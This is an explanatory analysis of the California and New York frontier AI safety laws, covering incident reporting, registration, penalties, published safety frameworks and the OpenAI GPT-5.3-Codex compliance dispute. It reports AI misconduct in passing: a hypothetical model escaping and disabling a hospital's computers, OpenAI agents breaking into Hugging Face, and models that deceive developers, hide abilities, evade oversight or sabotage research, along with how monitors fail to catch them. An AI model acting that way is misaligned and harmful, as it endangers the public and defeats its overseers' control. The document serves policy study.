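The rewrite made a few rules stricter. A startup that trains a frontier model must now report critical safety incidents, although the act, like California's law, sets no fine for failing to report them. The attorney general no longer has to prove that a company knew a statement was false. The threshold for mass casualties fell from 100 people to more than 50.

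### Lobbying and what the sponsors kept

Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against state AI laws, called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pressed hard for the changes. The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, said technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it.

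The deal gave the industry much of what it wanted. Berman and Oberfield, two lawyers writing in the *New York Law Journal*, concluded that the governor's amendments had "dampened considerably" the bill's reach. But the fundraisers do not prove that donations caused the rewrite. Hochul could also have wanted New York's law to match California's because a shared text weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

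Gounardes and Bores still presented the result as a victory. In their announcement on the New York State Senate's website, they stressed that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe a safety incident has occurred, and that repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million. Both provisions go further than SB 53. But that maximum fine is a tenth of the one the legislature had passed, and the reporting duty now applies to a much shorter list of incidents.

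Bores said the law "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation, the privacy association IAPP reported. Some safety advocates complained that the amendments had considerably watered it down, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). They were clearly right that the law is considerably weaker than the June bill, but Bores was comparing it with what other states had.

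### What a company that follows SB 53 must do differently

The final law, in the New York State Senate's text of S. 8828, shares SB 53's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Frameworks must cover the same ten subjects, and transparency reports have the same contents. A company can therefore use one set of documents for both, with these adjustments:

| Subject | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act | What changes for the company |
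|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | It must investigate and decide faster |
| Framework | Describe how the company "approaches" each subject | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject | It may need to expand vague passages |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | It needs consent for a different schedule |
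| Registration | None | A disclosure statement at least every two years | It must file by January 1, 2027 |
| Fees | None | A share of the state's costs | It must pay |
| New reporting duties | Only the legislature can add them | The regulator can add them | It must watch for new rules |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Repeat violations cost more |
| Federal standard for incident reports | Can replace the state's | Can replace the state's, but New York gets copies | It must send the copies |
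| Whistleblowers | Special protections | None in this law | Nothing, but it must still follow California's rules |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research | Nothing |

Law firms differ on how closely the New York law follows California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it tracks California's closely, with a few important exceptions. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls some of its provisions "a marked departure". Cooley's description fits better for a company's written documents. The departures are mostly in how the company deals with the state.

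eWEEK described the new frameworks as accounts of a company's general approach. That fits California's text better than New York's, which requires a company to describe in detail how it handles each issue. If a company writes that it "takes appropriate steps" to secure its unreleased weights, California might accept this as a description of its approach, but New York's attorney general could treat the framework as noncompliant because it lacks detail. The company will probably publish the same framework in both states, so any promises it adds to satisfy New York can also be enforced by California.

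### Faster incident reports

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The statute does not specify which date applies if the two differ. The earlier one makes more sense, since otherwise a company could delay its report by putting off a formal decision. Either way, a company has less room to wait for the end of an investigation than under SB 53, which does not define "discovering" an incident.

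In the earlier example, a company's model escapes and disables a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. If the company discovers this on August 5, it must report it to New York by August 8 and to California by August 20. It may know little after three days, but both states allow it to amend the report later. The 24-hour rule for emergencies is also the same in both states.

The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. New York copied California's four definitions of these incidents, so serious events outside those definitions can go unreported in both states.

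New York's regulator can accept a federal reporting standard only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's own rules or stricter. A federal rule that allowed 15 days for reporting might therefore satisfy California but not New York.

### Models that never leave California

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it may not apply to an unreleased model that a company trains and uses only in California. The law's definition of deployment no longer includes internal use. If employees in a New York office used the model, the state could argue that the model was operating there.

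This limit matters because some of the most serious risks can arise before release. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model. New York's requirement for summaries of internal-use risks is most valuable for unreleased models, but these are also the most likely to fall outside the state's reach. California has a stronger claim to regulate them because several of the main developers are based there.

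### Registration, ownership and fees

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs. The statement must give the company's names and addresses and name three people officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. The threshold is 50 percent if the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, so Google would probably list only its parent company.

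The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or other information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and may also publish everything in their statements except the contacts. The list alone will show which companies accept that the law covers them as large developers, which California's law does not make public.

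Like a license, the filing is required to operate legally, but the act doesn't let the regulator reject a company because its models are dangerous. After a hearing, the regulator can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general could probably also seek the ordinary penalty of up to $1 million, because the filing is a document the act requires.

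Large frontier developers must together pay the full cost of administering the act, in "pro rata shares". The statute does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. Hochul's September 2026 announcement gave no amounts and did not name the companies that would have to register, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

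### The new office and its power to make rules

The June bill would have sent companies' reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. The final law instead puts an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, in charge. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, and keeps the register. The public can also report suspected incidents to it. From 2028, it must publish an annual report that includes anonymized information about incidents and recommends any changes to the law.

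DIGIT can adopt regulations to carry out the act, and it can consider requiring companies to report or publish more information if that would promote safety and transparency. The statute's examples are information about what happened after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of companies' frameworks. The law firm Davis Polk lists this power among the notable differences from California, where officials can recommend changes but the legislature has to make them.

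DIGIT's power to add requirements is limited. It could probably make companies disclose how long outside testers had with a model, a requirement California dropped from its summer drafts. It would have a weaker case for requiring companies to hire auditors, since the act refers to reporting and publishing information. It almost certainly could not restore the ban on deploying dangerous models or lower the 10^26 threshold. Companies could challenge a new requirement in court as going beyond the statute.

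DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. California requires officials to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing on incident reports, while New York lets DIGIT decide whether to consider them. Narayan argues that DIGIT could use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports with other states, without a new law. This would help states that lack their own reporting rules, although each additional recipient would be another target for hackers. The reports remain exempt from New York's freedom of information law.

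### Penalties and exemptions

New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties from the same developers, and for the same kinds of violation, as in California. Three violations could cost a company up to $3 million in California and up to $7 million in New York. The two laws are cumulative, so a company that breaks one promise in its framework could face a penalty in each state.

The final act does not authorize the attorney general to seek an order stopping a company from deploying a model. It preserves remedies under other laws, but Gounardes evidently thinks the state needs more. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that in October 2026 he and another legislator proposed a follow-up bill that would allow orders to stop deployment.

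The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research. The June bill had exempted academic research at accredited universities anywhere. Read literally, the final text would regulate a university in another state if its frontier model operated in New York, but few universities could afford to train one.

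Because the act has no whistleblower provisions, employees in New York must rely on the state's general employment law. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert reminding technology workers that they could use her office's portal to report dangerous or illegal AI development, according to Spangler. The portal does not give them any new protection if their employer retaliates.

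### The start date and the state's preparations

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Section 3 of S. 8828 replaced the June bill's rule that the act would take effect 90 days after becoming law. Kilpatrick's note gives the date as July 1, 2027, which matches neither the statute nor the June bill.

The original bill was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but she did not sign the amendment postponing the act until March 27. On a literal reading, the original bill, including its ban on deploying dangerous models, was in force for eight days. This probably had little practical effect, because both houses had already passed the replacement.

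The state's preparations have so far been mostly administrative. In September 2026, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, a former compliance lawyer at an AI security company, as DIGIT's deputy director in charge of implementing the RAISE Act. Staff from the Department of Financial Services were already working on it with help from the state's technology and emergency services agencies, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, said DIGIT was building a process to examine companies' frameworks.

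James's enforcement unit, announced in November, will enforce state AI laws, investigate harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it, and was still hiring staff, EconoTimes reported.

Hochul did not announce a new rule in September, and DIGIT does not appear to have published any proposed regulations by early December. Companies can register through DIGIT's portal, but they still have little official guidance on how detailed a framework must be or how the state will divide its costs among them.

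## What was dropped between the bills, and does it matter?

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act instead require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The difference matters most when a company writes a weak plan and follows it. Under SB 1047, California could have asked a court to intervene before the model hurt anyone, whereas under the enacted laws the company has done what the state requires.

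### The four texts side by side

The table compares the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, the New York State Senate's June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, the California Legislature's enacted text of SB 53, and the New York State Senate's text of the rewritten RAISE Act.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
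| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, including some costly fine-tuned models | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage for some harms | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as SB 53 |
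| Limits on release | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only those in the company's own framework | Those in the company's own framework, plus registration |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None | None |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of critical harm | 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of critical harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; mostly after someone is hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; same incidents as SB 53 |
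| Internal use | Same assessment and ban as for release | Same safeguards and ban as for release | Part of the framework, with confidential summaries to the state | Same as SB 53, for models operating in New York |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | Employees responsible for safety risks | None |
| Computing-cluster duties | Customer checks, records and the ability to cut a customer off | None | None | None |
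| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, if there is harm or an imminent threat; damages and court orders | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, and DIGIT for registration |

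The shutdown duty is probably the smallest of these losses, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually turn it off anyway, and the duty did not cover downloaded copies. SB 1047 would still have made developers decide in advance when they would shut a model down, and make sure they could do it quickly. The law firm Goodwin (2025) makes the duty sound more drastic than it was by describing it as a requirement to build "kill switches" into models.

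Without the duties on computing clusters, the states have no independent way to detect a large training run. This has probably mattered little so far, because the leading developers are well known. But developers add themselves to New York's register, so it would not reveal an obscure company that trained a frontier model and did not register.

The audits are a bigger loss, because an auditor would have checked whether a company followed its plan and whether the plan was any good. Drafts of the RAISE Act included audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the bill that passed in June 2025 had neither.

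SB 53 also left out some of SB 1047's smaller duties, such as the yearly statement signed by a senior executive and the duty to plan for what other people might do to copies of a model. SB 53 does not mention modified copies made by others, but the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still wanted it to state explicitly that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated company has substantially changed the developer's model.

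### From reasonable care to a published plan

Suppose a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon by giving it a one-day multiple-choice quiz. The company's published plan allows release if the model scores below 90 percent. The model scores 85 percent, and the company releases it. Rival developers spend weeks testing similar models with outside virologists.

Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sued at once. The bill required developers to use a testing procedure that evaluated the risk with reasonable care, and the attorney general could have argued that a quiz was not enough. The court would have compared the company's plan with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. If the court agreed with the attorney general, it could have ordered the company to stop offering the model until the company had tested it properly. The yearly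 audit might also have exposed the problem.

New York's attorney general would have had a similar case under the June 2025 bill, and could also have sought a fine without showing that the model had hurt anyone. But the state would have had to find the weakness itself, since the bill did not require an audit.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can check whether the framework covers all ten required subjects and whether the company gave the quiz. If both are true, the company has complied. The attorney general might still have a case if the company had publicly called its testing rigorous, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The company could settle that case by describing the quiz more modestly.

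The amended RAISE Act would give New York slightly more information and authority. The company would have to describe its testing in detail, so outsiders could see how little it involved, and DIGIT could consider requiring more disclosure. But neither DIGIT nor the attorney general could use the act to make the company run a better test.

SB 53 sets no standard of rigor for assessing catastrophic risks, although its aim may be, as Goodwin wrote, to ensure that developers are "rigorously assessing" those risks before they release models widely. Both enacted laws include a legislative finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but a finding explains why a legislature acted and does not create a duty that the state can enforce.

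Both acts leave ordinary negligence law in place, so a person injured by a model could still sue its developer for carelessness and might use the developer's published plan as evidence. But that person could sue only after being injured, and would have to prove that better testing would have prevented the injury. The two states gave up a specific power to enforce reasonable care before a disaster.

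That power might have been hard to use. The attorney general would have needed experts to explain why the quiz was inadequate, and the company would have hired its own. If every developer had relied on a quiz, the comparison with rivals would have helped the company. A court order would also have come too late if the company had already published the model's weights.

SB 1047 would still have given companies a better reason to write a demanding plan, because the plan's quality would have counted in their favor if the state sued. Under the enacted laws, adding specific promises gives a company more ways to violate its own plan.

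### What a violation would cost

SB 1047's fines depended on the cost of training the model, while the other three texts set fixed maximums. For a training run that cost $500 million, the limits are:

| Text | First violation, up to | Each later violation, up to | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $50 million | $150 million | The violation causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or poses an imminent threat to public safety |
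| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | None beyond the violation itself |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | The company's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | The company's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year |

The SB 1047 figures are 10 and 30 percent of what the computing would have cost at average cloud prices when the company trained the model. A company that used its own chips might have spent much less than $500 million and still faced the same maximum. The fines would have applied only to violations from January 1, 2026. Under SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act, the amount also depends on how severe the violation is, so the fine for a minor one should be below the maximum.

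A company would have to violate SB 53 50 times to face the same maximum penalty as for one harmful violation of SB 1047. Under the amended RAISE Act, it would take 18 violations.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about broken safety promises that harm nobody. Suppose a company skips a safety test that it promised in its plan, and the model turns out to be harmless. Under SB 53, the company could owe $1 million. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a court order but not a $50 million fine, unless skipping the test had created an imminent threat. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* called SB 53's enforcement and penalties "much more lenient" than SB 1047's, which is true for violations that cause serious harm.

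If the model instead helped someone carry out an attack, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for the skipped test, plus damages and possibly punitive damages. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for the skipped test would still be $1 million. If the company had never promised to run the test, it would owe nothing under SB 53, however many people died, as long as it reported the incident and met its other duties.

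Newsom wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". SB 53's penalties are fairly clear, and the attorney general can enforce them without waiting for harm, but they are not severe for companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

### What the later laws added

SB 1047 would also have required a public safety plan, so the frameworks are not entirely new. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act list more of the subjects that a plan must cover, including how the company governs itself and whether a model might get around oversight during internal use. They also added:

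- a public transparency report with each new model;
- regular summaries for the state of risks from internal use;
- fines for breaking a safety plan even if no harm results;
- a broad ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- public reasons for material changes to the plan and for redactions;
- a way for the public to report incidents, and yearly state reports about them;
- in New York, a public register of large developers and a regulator that can require more disclosure.

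The state could learn of a new danger sooner from SB 53's summaries of internal use than from SB 1047's statements of compliance, which, after the first, were due only once a year. But SB 1047 required the company to assess a model before using it, while SB 53 leaves that to the company's framework.

### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody knew enough in 2024 or 2025 to write good safety rules. In his American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than "prescriptive rules can track". This is a good argument against writing a particular test into law, but a weaker one against the final version of SB 1047, which let developers choose their own tests. What counts as reasonable care can also change without new legislation, since a precaution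 that was good enough in 2024 might be careless in 2027.

A standard that can change is also hard to follow when few accepted practices exist. Representative Zoe Lofgren made this objection to SB 1047, and published frameworks could help answer it. Once companies have described their methods for a few years, courts and regulators will have a better idea of what a careful developer does. A duty of reasonable care would then be easier to apply, which is a reason to require disclosure first.

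Soon after Newsom signed the law, Scott Singer and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment made a related argument in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), presenting SB 53 as a model for "evidence-generating transparency measures". A year later, Ziosi and colleagues, who include both of them, added that California's experience could also provide evidence for federal policy. Some members of this group now have a stake in the law's success. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which supported SB 53, and Michael Chen works at the California office that receives incident reports.

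The need for evidence is a good reason to delay a ban on releasing dangerous models, but not to drop the audits and repeatable test records that would have produced evidence. Under SB 53, companies publish summaries of tests they designed themselves, so models may be hard to compare. Much of the information about internal use and incidents also stays confidential. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the audits removed from SB 53 were in line with Bommasani and colleagues' emphasis on independent evaluation.

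Disclosure also costs developers little. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 legally requires practices that large companies already claim to follow, which puts competitors on an equal footing. It predicts that customers, investors and acquirers will come to expect risk assessments, which may lead startups to adopt them too. Critics can fairly reply that a law that mostly requires what companies already do will not make those companies much safer. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition might push them to do less.

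Finally, the governors were willing to sign disclosure requirements, but neither had accepted a ban on releasing dangerous models. The disclosure approach has since spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing and following safety frameworks, and lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the California and New York laws.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In June 2026, however, it published a proposal for Congress to adopt the substance of the state laws while preempting them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its support suggests that disclosure is politically durable, but may also suggest that the laws do not constrain OpenAI much.

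### The case that disclosure leaves the main risks alone

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a very low floor: a developer must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law, so part of his point was that a company can break even a law this easy to follow. His summary is a little unfair because the law also requires incident reports and protects some whistleblowers, but it is accurate about the quality of the plan, which the law leaves to the company.

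Winshell, writing for the San Francisco Public Press, also argued that California had given up safety and liability provisions to pass a law first. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more concerned about the lack of regular compliance checks. These are separate problems, because audits could catch a company that lies about its testing but would not improve an honest company's plan that relies on a quiz.

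Defenders of disclosure expect outsiders to supply some of the pressure on companies to write better frameworks. Journalists and researchers can compare frameworks, and a company may be embarrassed if its own is plainly worse than its rivals'. This could work well on a company that depends on a reputation for safety. Disclosure is less likely to sway customers, because someone choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay more for better protection against biological weapons. Most of the people such a weapon would hurt are not the company's customers, and they cannot protect themselves by reading its framework.

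Companies that think the danger is exaggerated are the most likely to write weak plans. Such a company can honestly disclose that it does little, and neither state can require it to do more under these laws.

Ziosi and colleagues agree that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They write that California still needs stronger outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces more capable ones. SB 1047 at least partly met each need with its audits, its wider list of incidents, and a rule that developers explain how their tests addressed the possibility that one model could help create another dangerous one. Nobody knows how well those provisions would have worked, but California would have been testing them by now.

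## Have developers complied with SB 53?

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published a framework to comply with SB 53, and Google and Meta have revised frameworks they already had. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

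### The published frameworks

| Company | Framework | Published | Relation to the company's earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | September 22, 2025; revised April 17, 2026 | A new version of the same policy |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 19, 2025; revised three times by July 24, 2026 | A separate document |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 30, 2025; revised June 30, 2026 | A light revision of its August 2025 policy |
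| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | A separate document |

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the company's policy to May 2024, long before SB 53. xAI also already had a policy and changed little to comply. It added the statute's definition of catastrophic risk and a declaration that the document complies with the law (xAI, 2025). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 43 commitments from xAI's August policy to the December document and found that the company had weakened or removed one, strengthened three and added five.

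Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for regulators and kept their better-known voluntary policies. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) explained that the RSP would describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

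OpenAI (2026) made a similar arrangement almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Its new document covers both California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work. OpenAI had told Fortune in February that it was confident it complied with SB 53, so it presumably thought its existing documents were enough before it published the new one.

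Having two documents matters because SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its frontier AI framework but not its other policies. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's compliance framework is much thinner than the RSP and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI. Anthropic's approach is lawful, and companies would probably stop publishing ambitious goals if they could be fined for missing them. But Anthropic's approach leaves California unable to enforce the RSP directly. The state could still act if Anthropic misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk, for example by claiming to follow the RSP while ignoring it.

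Until February 2026, the RSP committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to delay development only while Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities. Because the pause commitment was in the voluntary RSP, Anthropic could drop it without changing the document it had written for SB 53.

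### How the companies set risk thresholds

SB 53 requires each framework to describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI's December framework had the most precise numbers. Under it, xAI could release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

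These numbers measure a model's safeguards and honesty more than its capabilities. xAI listed several tests of dangerous knowledge, including one on practical virology, but did not set a score at which it would act. It devoted one sentence to reviewing models before extensive internal use, in which it promised to consider risks such as "oversight evasion" but did not explain how.

Gallagher reports that xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty score of 71.9 percent a week after adopting its honesty limit in August 2025. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the company faced no penalty. In June 2026, with the law in force, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable.

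xAI's June revision made 44 material changes by the study's definition, and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from the company. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for a material change, so xAI appears to have violated the law unless it published one that Zhu missed. The statute does not define "material," but the revision replaced a numerical limit on deployment with a judgment call, which would be hard to describe as minor.

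OpenAI describes its thresholds in words. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The company uses three tests as warning signs, so its staff must judge what passing them means.

Google's thresholds also became less precise a week before Newsom signed SB 53. One had covered a model that substantially sped up AI progress, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened," but it is now harder to tell when a model has crossed this threshold.

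Meta loosened its rule for models that cross a risk threshold. Its earlier framework barred the release of a model with a "high" risk, while its 2026 version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta did disclose the change publicly, in its changelog.

Anthropic changed its risk tiers or thresholds in March, June and July 2026. It published a changelog showing which thresholds it says it revised, but Zhu found that the company had removed the three earlier versions from its website. Readers therefore cannot compare the texts to check whether the new thresholds are stricter.

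### What studies have measured

No published study appears to have scored the frameworks or transparency reports against the requirements of SB 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) came out before the law took effect and scored twelve developers against 65 criteria of its own. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how such laws affect companies' risk management.

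In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute criticized the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions.

The panel included two people with a stake in the debate over these laws: Stuart Russell, who supported SB 1047, and Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. But even if xAI deserved its D, the grade would not show that the company had broken the law. SB 53 does not require numerical thresholds or audits, so a company can comply with a framework that experts consider poor.

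Zhu's study comes closest to testing a duty in the statute, because it examined how companies explain changes to their frameworks. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, covering 710 commitments. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn what had changed and in which direction.

Companies had published explanations for eight of the 12 pairs. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 252, or 64 percent, failed this test. The explanations omitted 118 of those 252 and mentioned the rest only vaguely. Across all 12 pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

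Disclosure did not improve after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies failed to identify 60 percent of the changes in the three explained revisions before that date and 67 percent in the five after it. Two of those five are weak evidence about SB 53, because one was to Anthropic's voluntary RSP and the other was by Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. Without them, the share is 66 percent by Zhu's counts. But the remaining three revisions, by Google, Meta and Microsoft, are too few to show what effect the law had.

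Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help classify the changes, and checked the results with further runs of Claude models. No second person independently classified the changes. The models' answers often differed on whether an explanation was clear or vague, so the 64 percent figure is less certain than the finding that most changes weakened a commitment.

A company can also comply with SB 53 without identifying many of its changes, because the justification it must publish can give only general reasons.

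Microsoft's revision suggests that a legal minimum can lower a company's standards. In February 2026, the company switched from discussing possible improvements to its framework every six months to discussing them at least every twelve. In its changelog, it described the change as aligning with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year but allows more frequent ones.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

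OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework bars OpenAI from releasing such a model without suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive proof the model was this capable, but treated it as high to be cautious because it had passed all three warning tests.

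OpenAI did add safeguards against customers using the model for hacking. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required some heavy users of risky features to verify their identities. The dispute is about misalignment safeguards, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research while the company's own staff are using it.

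The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required for any model rated High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. If the allegation was correct, OpenAI violated SB 53, which makes a company's own framework binding.

OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. The company admitted in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could imply that high cybersecurity capability alone was enough to require the safeguards. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

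Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The researcher Steven Adler and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

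OpenAI's system card gives the critics some support. In it, the company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had watched the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. That observation weakens OpenAI's claim about autonomy, though it does not prove that the model could plan and carry out sabotage on its own.

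The company also conceded that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for safeguards. The monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed the model's actions separately instead of checking each one before it happened.

Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore depends mostly on how to read its framework. If a High rating in cybersecurity alone required misalignment safeguards, OpenAI broke its promise and could owe a penalty even though nobody was hurt. If the framework also required long-range autonomy, OpenAI has a much better defense, although a court might still examine how it reached its conclusion about the model.

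No court has decided whether to read a framework by its plain words or by what the company says it meant. Relying on the company's account would weaken SB 53 considerably, because a developer could say after a release that it never intended to make an inconvenient promise. SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend its framework before releasing the model and explain the change afterwards, which would have been safer. Zhu's collection of framework versions, completed in September 2026, contains no version of the Preparedness Framework with the clearer wording OpenAI had promised.

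The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on possible investigations. It has not announced a finding since. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

Gallagher makes a weaker allegation against Google. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A Google spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied to the update, then added that Google had run more.

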